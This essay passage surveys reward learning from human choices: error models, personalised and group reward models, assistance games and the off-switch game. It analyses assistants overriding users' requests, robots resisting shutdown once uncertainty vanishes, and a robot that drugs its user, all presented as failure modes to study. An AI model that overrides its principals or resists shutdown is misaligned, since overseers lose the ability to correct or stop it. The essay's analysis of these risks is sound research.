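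The experiments by Hong and colleagues were more reassuring than the formula. Ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the system inferred the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually replaced an ideal pilot with a model of how these people flew, the error in the inferred position fell steadily.

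There was only one number to learn, though, and the researchers knew its true value. They could also see how people flew when the goal was known. A system that must learn a person's biases and goals from the same behaviour faces the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that people with a known bias can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational people. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random problems, seven of the eight could make the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, if the system knew the bias exactly and had enough data.

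Good choices can be the same for many different rewards. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward she had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. The system's typical probability for the correct reward started at 25%. It stayed there after the system watched the first driver and rose to 50% after it watched the second.

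Ordinary Boltzmann noise can help in the same way. A perfect chooser always takes the better of two options, so her choices don't show how much better she finds it. If her choices have Boltzmann noise, she errs less often when the difference is larger, and the frequency of her errors shows how strongly she prefers the better option.

Chan and colleagues also tested a system that didn't know the person's bias and assumed Boltzmann rationality instead. It could do worse than a system that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. In one case, a short-sighted walker went to a small reward nearby because she couldn't see a larger one further away. The system inferred that the small reward was nearly as good as the large one.

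A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. A system given the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped. But each simulated person had only one bias, chosen from a list the researchers had written. Real people have several at once, and some of these may not have been identified yet.

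### Is random noise good enough after all?

Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 in these comparisons. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured the Boltzmann model's β instead. They asked people to pursue known goals and chose the β that best fitted what people did. With this β, the system later inferred rewards more accurately, even when people's mistakes were systematic.

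They also found that setting β too low is safer than setting it too high. Suppose a person makes a choice that has a reward 1 lower than the best one available. Under her true reward, the formula gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β). This upper limit is 37% when β is 1, but less than 1% when β is 5. A system with a high β may therefore reject the true reward after a few mistakes.

A lower β makes the system less certain of a wrong conclusion, but it doesn't identify the right one. In the procrastinator example in the second section, a very low β left the system with almost no information about what she wanted.

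Shah has become more sympathetic to the Boltzmann model. He told Filan that a useful model mainly has to give every action some probability and give better actions more, which the Boltzmann formula does. But he also pointed out that the formula treats a systematic mistake as an unlikely run of random errors, like a coin that comes up tails every time, so a system will tend to infer that the person wanted the result.

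A randomised trial from 2026 shows how easily this could happen with real people. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang had 211 participants help plan a route for Elfie, a cartoon elf who wants to reach a cookie without falling off a cliff. They told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. Elfie's goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw her move.

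People who believed the ground was slippery kept Elfie further from the edge, whether they were choosing between two routes, correcting a route or interrupting one. The part of this change mediated by their beliefs about the danger averaged 0.46 standard deviations. A system that assumed everyone knew the ground was stable could conclude that some of them liked long routes.

The instructions were blunt, and changes in the beliefs that the researchers measured didn't explain all of the effect, so participants may partly have been giving the feedback they thought the instructions called for. But the trial supports the earlier concern that one false belief can distort every kind of feedback, so a system can't correct the distortion by collecting another kind. It can instead ask people what they believe, as Shaheen and colleagues did. They also cite a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that estimates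 a person's beliefs about the environment together with her reward.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The methods so far assume that people already know what they want. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers best, and her early choices are neither slips nor biases. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a system can infer about a person's preferences while that person is still learning them.

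They first assume only that her average loss, compared with always picking the best genre, shrinks towards zero as she learns. A system can then find her favourite genre but nothing else about her tastes. If she watches only thrillers, the system can't tell whether she dislikes everything else or likes every genre equally and has no reason to switch.

The simple method that works in this case is to assume that she wants whatever she chose last. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the total loss from this method exceeds her own by at most a small constant. A navigation assistant using it would follow the driver's latest choice rather than the nine before it.

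The system can learn more if her estimates of what she likes become accurate and she still occasionally chooses genres she likes less, as the Boltzmann formula predicts. Suppose β is 1, and after 100 films she has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries. The system infers that thrillers are better than comedies by ln(60/30), or about 0.7, and comedies better than documentaries by ln(30/10), or about 1.1. Her early experiments distort these figures, but matter less as she watches more. If she learns at a reasonable rate, the system's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of films.

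The guarantee is weak for genres she rarely watches, and it doesn't apply until she has tried every genre. It also requires the system to know β, and it assumes that she is discovering a taste she already had. If watching thrillers makes her like them, there is no fixed reward for her choices to converge on.

### Would a better error model mean fewer overrides?

An assistant that allowed for false beliefs would avoid imposing some rewards that people do not hold. If a driver took the river road only because she wrongly thought the motorway was jammed, the assistant wouldn't have to conclude that she likes the river, and so wouldn't send her that way on evenings when she wanted the motorway.

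But the assistant would now have a reason to refuse when she asked for the river road. If she only wants to get home, the motorway is the better choice because it saves her eight minutes on average. The better the assistant's model of her mistakes, the more confidently it can overrule them. Milli and colleagues showed that a robot that understands a person's errors gains by disobeying her.

Suppose the assistant can't tell whether she is wrong about the traffic or wants to see the river, because both explanations predict the same request. If she wants to see the river, the river road is worth 10 minutes more to her than the motorway. If the assistant considers a false belief 70% likely, it refuses, because refusing saves her 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 minutes on average and loses her the equivalent of 0.3 × 10 = 3. At 50%, it obeys, because refusing would save her 4 minutes and lose her 5. If the two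 explanations also predict the same choices on other evenings, the assistant can't learn from her trips which probability to use.

A longer list of biases also gives a system more ways to dismiss a request. The system that Evans and colleagues built could infer that someone preferred the café even though she ate doughnuts on two trips out of three. That is useful if she regrets the doughnuts. But an assistant with the same model could treat the river as a temptation that keeps the driver from getting home. It could then dismiss her request even if she made it most evenings, whereas an assistant using the Boltzmann model could do so only while the request was rare.

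All these methods still try to infer a single reward behind a person's choices in a given task. If the driver wants to get home quickly on most evenings and to see the river on others, the system has to record one of these wants as a bias unless someone has told it what distinguishes the evenings. The man in the cafeteria wants whichever dessert he sees first. A better error model would measure precisely how much the layout affects him and subtract that effect, but he may have no preference that is independent of the layout. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in reward learning, which doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

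An error model is less dangerous if the assistant uses it to decide what to tell the driver. If the assistant suspects she is wrong about the traffic, it can tell her the motorway is clear and take the river road if she still asks for it. This corrects a false belief without the assistant having to know what she wants. Giving information helps less with temptation, because someone tempted by a doughnut shop usually knows the relevant facts already.

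## Can a system learn many rewards instead of one?

The driver on the motorway may have a neighbour who always takes the river road. A system that fits one reward to the whole street has to treat one of them as mistaken, however well it models human error. It could instead learn a separate reward for each person, or for each group of similar people.

### Doubt and disagreement

A spread of possible rewards can reflect a system's uncertainty about what one person wants, or differences in what people want. Collecting more data reduces the uncertainty but not the differences between people.

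In the earlier example of a 60/40 split between A and B, a system that assumes one shared reward estimates that A is better by 0.41. The margin of error on that estimate is about 0.40 after 100 choices and about 0.04 after 10,000. The extra data makes the estimate more precise, but the people still disagree just as much. If they disagree because they want different things, the system has precisely estimated a reward that none of them holds.

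A system can also make the opposite error. If it mistakes disagreement among people for its own uncertainty, it will keep asking questions to settle something that has no single answer.

When people disagree, a system can use the split in their preferences to estimate what a new person prefers. If 60% of drivers prefer the motorway, the system can start by assuming a 60% chance that a new driver prefers it, then revise that estimate as she makes choices.

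### Sorting people into types

In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) set out a general way to learn many rewards. They assume that each demonstration has its own reward, drawn from an unknown shared distribution, which the system learns from all the demonstrations together. The demonstrations may come from different people or from one person doing different tasks.

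In the simplest version, there are only a few types of people. Suppose the system already knows of two. For the first, the motorway is better by 1, and for the second, the river road is better by 1. The first type makes up 60% of drivers, and β is 1. A new driver takes the river road twice and then the motorway. Each choice multiplies the odds by about 2.7 in favour of the type that prefers the road she took.

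| After she takes | Motorway type | River type |
|---|---|---|
| (no trips yet) | 60% | 40% |
| River road | 36% | 64% |
| River road | 17% | 83% |
| Motorway | 36% | 64% |

In practice, the system also has to learn the types. It starts with a guess at each type's reward and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, as in the table. Then it refits each type's reward, giving the new driver's choices 64% weight for the river type and 36% for the motorway type, and updates its estimate of the share of people in each type. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Statisticians call this *expectation–maximisation*.

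A system doesn't have to fix the number of types in advance. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes methods that use a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that lets new clusters form when existing ones explain a demonstration badly.

All of this requires several choices from the same person. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of users prefer short answers to long ones, and 60% prefer a formal tone to a casual one, but each user answered only one of the two questions. The same 60% might want answers that are both short and formal. Or only 20% might want both, while 40% want short casual answers and 40% want long formal ones. Both cases would produce the same survey results, so more data of this kind couldn't separate them, but asking each user both questions would. As noted earlier, few public datasets record who gave each answer.

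### A spread of scores for each answer

Developers who don't know which person made which judgment can still try to detect that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that ordinary reward models in effect combine people's preferences by a voting rule, proposed *distributional preference learning* to do this. Their model gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version the distribution is normal, and the network predicts its mean μ and standard deviation σ from the text of the answer.

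To predict a comparison, the model draws a score for each answer and picks the higher. Training minimises this loss whenever someone prefers answer a to answer b:

loss = −log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expression after the minus sign is the log of the probability that a's score is higher. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 76% of people will prefer a. If both standard deviations are 3, it predicts 59%. The network can therefore fit a divided vote by widening the distributions instead of moving the means together.

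Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. For half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The model didn't know which instruction applied. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores depended on the answer itself:

r² = variance of the mean scores across answers ÷ (that variance + average variance within an answer)

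The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers combined the two, so the method detected that a hidden factor was affecting the choices. A second version, which allows distributions of any shape, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The r² values depend heavily on the version, so a single one is hard to interpret, but the fall was similar in both.

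The researchers then used the distributions to make a reward model more cautious. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and such answers often look helpful. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. When the researchers ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each answer's score distribution, the second version of their model ranked the harmful answer higher for 13%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness on harmless prompts was about the same as the ordinary model's (66% against 68%).

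The method has two limits when it is used to serve people with different preferences. It treats careless mistakes as hidden context too, so a wide distribution may reflect either disagreement or a confusing question. And it can show that people are divided over an answer, but not which side a particular user is on.

### Inferring what one user wants

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) addresses that second limit with two networks. An *encoder* takes a few comparisons from one user and produces a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that describes her. A reward model then scores each answer given z and predicts her choices from those scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

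Engineers train both networks together to predict each user's choices, with a penalty that keeps the encoder close to a standard prior unless moving away improves the predictions. Nobody has to define the types or supply users' age or nationality. A new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates her z, and the system scores answers for her.

The test used simulated users built from a public dataset that rates chatbot answers on several qualities. One kind of user always preferred the more honest answer, and the other always preferred the more helpful one. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the personalised model predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for an ordinary reward model. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61% and 53%.

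The ordinary model scored 50% partly because the researchers removed the comparisons on which all users agreed. If two equally common types of user always disagree, no single ranking can be right more than half the time. The test shows that the method can find differences that exist, but not how large the differences between real users are.

The system can also choose which comparisons to ask about. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the ones that would reveal the most about z gave the same performance with half as many questions.

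Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this method can end up learning a single reward after all. If users supply few comparisons and the reward model is powerful, it can learn to predict fairly well from the answers alone, without using z. The encoder then produces much the same z for everyone. Statisticians call this *posterior collapse*.

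They tested for collapse by reversing every choice in a user's comparisons, creating an imaginary user who wanted the opposite. In a working system, the imaginary user's average z was roughly the original with its signs reversed, whereas in a collapsed system the two were the same. On an easy dataset about favourite pets, a system built on a language model with 3 billion parameters passed the test and one built on a model with 8 billion failed it. Kim and Kim's remedy includes training the encoder to reverse the signs of z when the choices are reversed, and they report that the remedy reduces collapse and improves predictions.

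Collapse is worrying because it is hard to notice from outside. The company believes it has a personal model of each user, but the system still applies the majority's reward to minority users.

### Serving the worst-off group

Even after learning several rewards, developers must decide how to train a chatbot that everyone shares. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first sort people into groups, using a version of expectation–maximisation that assigns each person entirely to the group whose reward best explains her choices. At each training step, they then find the group with the lowest expected reward and adjust the chatbot in that group's favour.

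They first showed how an ordinary reward model treats a minority, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

The reward model did no better than chance for the minority, even when the majority was only twice as large. The sorting method put every simulated user in the right group by its fourth round.

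They then compared the trained chatbots with the original one, using GPT-4 as the judge. After ordinary training on the 10-to-1 data, the minority's preferred style won 45% to 46% of the time in three tests. After max-min training, it won 56% to 60%, and the majority also did slightly better. Each test used only 50 prompts, so the figures are rough, but the minority's win rate was higher after max-min training in all three.

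The max-min rule has odd consequences when interests really conflict. In the college-aid example, richer students each lose 1 from hearing about the grant, and poorer students each lose 10 from not hearing about it. If the chatbot mentions the grant with probability q, the richer students lose q on average and the poorer ones lose 10 × (1 − q). The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 10/11, so the chatbot mentions the grant about 91% of the time, even if only one student in a thousand is poor.

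The result also depends on where each group's scale starts. The calculation above measures losses from each group's favourite option, but comparisons don't require this. Adding 20 to all the poorer students' scores would change none of the predicted choices, but those students would then never count as worst off, and the chatbot would never mention the grant. As with average utility, someone has to choose a convention for comparing the groups.

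A group's reward still averages over its members, because Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's preference as the share of its members who choose each answer. Suppose that in a group of 20 people who like short answers, 12 like them as lists and 8 as prose. The group's reward will be higher for lists, and the system will treat the other eight members' choices as mistakes, as an ordinary reward model would have treated the whole group's. More groups would help, but there would then be fewer choices to learn each group's reward from. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing groups makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

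### How long people take to choose

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to adapt to people unlike any in the training data. They include some of a new person's choices in a language model's input and ask it to predict her next choice. The model adapts without retraining.

They use the same account of decisions as Echenique and colleagues, in which people decide faster when their preference is stronger. If choosing the first option counts as +1 and choosing the second counts as −1, the averages over many choices are as follows.

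| Gap in value | Average choice | Average time (model's units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.12 |

The average choice levels off as the gap grows, because someone with a strong preference already chooses the same option nearly every time. But dividing half the average choice by the average time gives the gap in every row. For the last row, 0.5 × 0.96/0.12 = 4.

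Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified language model given only choices will mispredict some new people, however many examples it gets. This result is better read as a limit of that model, which relies on a fixed linear rule to undo the flattening. They present it as a basic limit on what choices reveal, but if a person follows the Bradley–Terry formula and answers enough varied questions, standard statistics can recover her reward from her choices alone, up to the usual ambiguity about β.

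With simulated people of an unfamiliar type, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69% to 88%, but for familiar types they lowered it from 93% to 91%. In an experiment, 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would get one of the pair at random. When the model had 16 example choices, response times raised its accuracy for unfamiliar people from 63% to 71%. The researchers treated these unfamiliar people as a small group sharing one reward, so the model was still predicting for a group.

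The method of Echenique and colleagues recovers only a population's average preference. One choice and one response time give a very noisy estimate of what a person wants, and the noise cancels only when the estimates are averaged across people. On choices by 98 people between earlier and later payments, their estimate of the average preference had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Choices alone reached 0.993 to 0.994, so response times had little room to improve the estimate on this dataset.

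Response times are also harder to interpret when people choose between chatbot answers than when they choose between snacks. Someone may take a minute to choose between two answers because she is torn, or because both are long. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to allow for reading time, and Sun and colleagues accept that response times may be hard to measure reliably outside the laboratory.

### Do personal rewards predict real people better?

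Most of the large gains above come from simulated users designed to disagree. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked for similar gains in PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of real people's choices between chatbot answers. Community Alignment covers 15,000 people in five countries.

They split each user's reward into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

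reward for user u = features of the answer × (shared weights + personal weights of u)

They fitted both parts together, then set all the personal weights to zero and checked how much worse the predictions became. For 200 users of Community Alignment, who typically supplied 225 comparisons each, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the noise. The shared part accounted for all of the improvement over an existing reward model, raising accuracy from 64% to about 67%. On both datasets, weights fitted to a particular user predicted that user's choices no better than weights fitted to somebody else.

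They also tried adapting to 60 new users, using 5 to 50 comparisons per user. This never beat the shared reward, and with only five comparisons it was about 1 percentage point worse because the personal weights were fitting noise.

The method can find personal rewards when they exist. For simulated users with conflicting tastes, a user's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, they recovered it with the same number of comparisons per user.

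The result still doesn't prove that people want the same things. The shared reward mispredicted a third of the choices in Community Alignment, and some of those errors may reflect wants that the method couldn't represent. For example, a user might like jokes in some conversations but not in others, which no fixed set of personal weights would capture. Even in the simulation, the method matched only about half of the users to their own tastes. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that there was no reliable benefit with this data and this kind of model, and the evidence doesn't support a broader claim.

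They also found why an earlier personalised method, LoRe, had seemed so accurate. The published code stored each preferred answer as ordinary text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so the model could distinguish them by their formatting. When the researchers fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model it was meant to improve on.

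### Errors that belong to one person

Even an accurate personal reward model only predicts what someone will choose. Poddar and colleagues say their argument is less about irrationality than about people who may all be rational but want different things. They fit each user's reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, and Chakraborty and colleagues use the same formula to fit each group's reward. If a user makes the same mistake every time, these methods learn it as something she wants.

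Suppose 100 drivers all want to get home quickly, but ten of them take the river road because they wrongly believe that the motorway is usually jammed. A system that learned one reward for everybody would favour the motorway, because the other 90 drivers outnumber the ten. A system that learned a reward for each type of driver would identify the ten as a group that likes the river. It would no longer override them when they asked for the river road, but it might also send them that way when they had expressed no preference, adding eight minutes to each trip.

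In 2011, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf gave each demonstrator a separate β, so that a careless person's choices would count for less, but they called the exponential formula "rather awkward and hard to justify". Their alternative is to state how far from optimal a person's behaviour is likely to be, and then consider every reward under which she loses no more than that. This method doesn't assume a particular pattern of mistakes, but it still assumes that she does fairly well by her own standards, which isn't true of the procrastinator in the second section.

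Personal rewards also don't automatically help the driver from the start of this discussion. The navigation assistant already had a reward fitted to her alone, and it refused her because of that reward. Her problem was that she wanted different things on different evenings. The multi-task method could help if the assistant treated each evening as a separate task with its own reward.

Suppose the assistant has learned that she wants the motorway on 90% of evenings and the river road on 10%, and that the right road is better by 1 each time. When she asks for the river road, the odds in favour of the motorway fall from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, so the assistant still refuses. She would have to ask three times that evening before it agreed. If the right road is better by 3, a slip is much less likely, and one request raises the probability that she wants the river road to 69%, which is enough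 for the assistant to agree.

That is better than having to ask ten times. But the assistant obeys her only if it estimates that she rarely makes mistakes when this much is at stake, and it would need other evidence for that estimate. A recorded trip might supply some, since a driver who follows the river past a dozen junctions is unlikely to have made a mistake at every one.

### Should chatbots learn personal preferences?

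In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who doesn't exist. Someone whose preferences on tone, length and formality are all in the minority gets a chatbot that matches none of them. Gârbacea says personalisation can help such users without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a set of personalised writing and prediction tasks.

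Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights fitted to five comparisons made predictions slightly worse, so the claim that nobody loses is too strong. But the basic objection to pooling holds whenever people differ and don't need to share an answer, as with the Pell Grant.

The most serious objections are that a system with a detailed model of a user could learn which arguments and emotional appeals work best on her, and could gradually shift her preferences towards something profitable and then satisfy them, much as the recommender system did with Bob. Gârbacea replies that a chatbot with one style for everybody also shapes people, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. That is evidence that pooled systems influence people too, but it doesn't make a system that knows a person's weak points any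 safer.

Privacy is a separate problem. A harmless-looking record of someone's tastes can reveal her politics, health or finances. Even a secure system built with good intentions could narrow what people see. If it learns that a user likes articles from one political side, it may keep supplying them. It may also satisfy her present tastes so well that she never develops new ones, just as a driver whose car always takes the motorway may never find out that she likes driving by the river.

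Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalization", which allows some behaviour to vary between users and keeps the rest the same for all.

| Treatment | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Topics that involve values, sensitive content, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety, anything that could harm other people |

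The first and last rows are fairly easy to accept. They also let an auditor check the behaviour that is supposed to be constant, which answers the objection that nobody could audit a chatbot that behaved differently for every user. The middle row contains most of the difficult cases. A user's political reading affects mainly her, but it can affect others when she votes. Gârbacea proposes exposing people to a range of views even when their learned preferences favour something else. This would go against an inferred reward for the user's own good, though many people may also want to avoid being trapped in a bubble.

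Gârbacea wants users to be able to see, correct and delete what a system has inferred about them, and to state preferences that take precedence over the inferred ones. This is the most important safeguard against a system overriding its users. Once the driver had said which road she wanted, the number of evenings she had spent on the motorway would no longer matter.

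## Does uncertainty about the reward protect people from being overridden?

Gârbacea's safeguard works only if someone writes it into the system as a rule. Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley have proposed that a system could defer to people without such a rule, provided it is uncertain about what they want. The driver's request would then be valuable information about what she wants, and the navigation assistant might take the river road because its own calculations favoured deferring to her.

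### A game in which only the person knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only she knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior over possible rewards and learns from what she does. Later papers call this an *assistance game*.

Ordinary IRL treats the person as if she were acting alone. In the game, she can also act to teach the robot. In one example, she values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. On her own, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. If the robot expects this and starts out treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she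 makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00 from her own work, but the robot infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. For the shape she wants, the next block has to go at the side. For the other shape, the side and the top are equally good. She puts her block at the side. Her second choice looks like a small mistake, but it is the better one because of what the robot learns from it. Whether a robot expects such signals can determine whether she can stop it.

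A robot that assumes she acts as though she were alone gives this move a probability of 1 if she wants the first shape and 1/2 if she wants the second. If the robot began 70% sure that she wanted the second, the move raises its probability for the first from 30% to only 46%, so it completes the wrong shape. Putting the block on top would have led to the same result. Once the robot is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing she does can stop it from completing that shape, no matter how rational it assumes she is.

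A robot that reads her moves as signals reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put her block on top to avoid confusion. So if she puts it at the side, the robot concludes that she wants the first shape, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in games where her actions can distinguish all the possible goals, and they confirmed it in a simple block-building simulation. However, someone who wants the second shape but puts her block at the side without thinking will get the first. She can learn to signal to this robot, but no signal works on the other one.

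### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a single decision. A robot is unsure how much its plan is worth to a person. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that the plan is worth 2 to her with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth

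0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.5

If the robot waits and she never makes a mistake, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure its plan is good therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

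Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability q. Waiting is worth

0.7 × 2 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × (−3) × q = 1.4 − 2.3q

This beats acting at once as long as q is below about 39%. The limit falls quickly as the robot grows more confident.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Highest q at which waiting is better |
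|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 39% |
| 95% | 1.75 | 1.9 | 7% |
| 99.9% | 1.995 | 1.998 | 0.15% |

In most models of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, she wrongly stops the good plan 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 5% of the time. The robot then waits for her decision unless it is more than 92% sure that the plan is good.

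When the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² × (average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the plan's value) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions aren't random. The second is what it would expect to lose if they were, like a lightning strike cutting its power. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error by treating an erring person as someone whose goal at that moment is to minimise her own utility. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls this treatment counterintuitive.

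Like Milli and colleagues, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. Their example is a self-driving car, which shouldn't give an unaccompanied toddler an off switch. They also don't recommend making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with more doubt than its evidence justifies defers more but is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

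### How an unusual person comes to look unreliable

The robot cannot directly observe q. It has to estimate how often a person errs, and the result depends on its estimate of what she wants.

Suppose an assistant proposes 100 plans with the payoffs above, and is 95% sure that each one is good. It expects a faultless person to refuse about five. A driver with unusual tastes refuses 20, and she is right every time. If the assistant doesn't question its 95%, it can explain so many refusals only as mistakes:

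0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.20, so q is about 17%

That is well above the 7% limit, so the assistant stops asking her. In fact, only 80% of the plans were good for her. Acting at once is worth 1.0 to her on average, while waiting would be worth 1.6.

A better assistant would consider that its 95% figure might be right for most drivers but wrong for this one. To do that, it needs a prior that includes people like her and some way to distinguish her preferences from her mistakes. The off-switch theorem assumes both, so it shows what a robot does with well-founded doubt but not how the robot comes to have it.

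### When there is nothing left to learn

In these games, the robot defers to the person because her decisions give it information about the reward, and it loses that reason to defer if her decisions stop being informative.

Suppose a system considers two rewards equally likely. Acting on one of them now would be worth 10 if it is the right one and 0 if it isn't, or 5 on average. If people switched the system off and managed without it, they would achieve 7, so being switched off is better than acting now. But the system can also keep running, watch people until it knows which reward is right, and then act on it for 10. Unless watching lowers that value by more than 3, the system has a reason to resist being switched off today, and once it has finished watching, it has no reason to consult anyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the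 problem of *fully updated deference*.

A system that has really learned what people want can reasonably be left to act on its own, if the right reward was among the candidates it considered. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI has a reason to ask about colours but none to listen when people object to paperclips, because it has no doubt that it should make them.

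The robot with a sign error in its reward function, described earlier, has the same defect. Carey argues that the off-switch theorems would apply in practice only if a system were uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their game, in which the robot can learn only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

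Some uncertainty about the reward never goes away, and it doesn't protect people either. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as relativity predicts. No experiment can favour one theory over the other, but a physicist can use either, so the difference doesn't matter. Evidence also can't change the relative probability of two rewards that predict identical behaviour, but the difference between them matters because it changes what a system should do.

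A comment on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee. She may want it, or she may wish she drank less but be unable to wake up without it. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to her in the first case and −1 in the second, and the system thinks the second is 60% likely. The system learns nothing by letting her decide, since she will pour the coffee either way. Leaving her alone has an expected value of −0.2 and taking the coffee away has a value of 0, so the system overrides her even though it is as uncertain as before. To leave her alone, it would need one of the normative assumptions discussed earlier, such as treating what she says about her coffee as evidence.

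In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong also criticizes the game's assumption that the person already knows her reward. If the robot can drug her in its first move, it can explain whatever she does next by a compound reward like the "twisted" one in the heroin example. The robot then appears only to be learning what she wants, but in practice it has chosen her goal.

### Many rounds and costly questions

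The off-switch game lasts for one round, and asking is free. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, changed both assumptions.

In their version, the game lasts 100 rounds. In the first round, the robot proposes an action and the person tells it to switch off. The robot correctly infers that the action would do harm. But it has 99 rounds left and another action that might be good, so it stays on, does nothing that round, and proposes the other action in the next. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the person give a third answer, "wait". If she can reject a proposal without ending the game, then an order to switch off means that no other action the robot could propose is worth taking, so the robot obeys.

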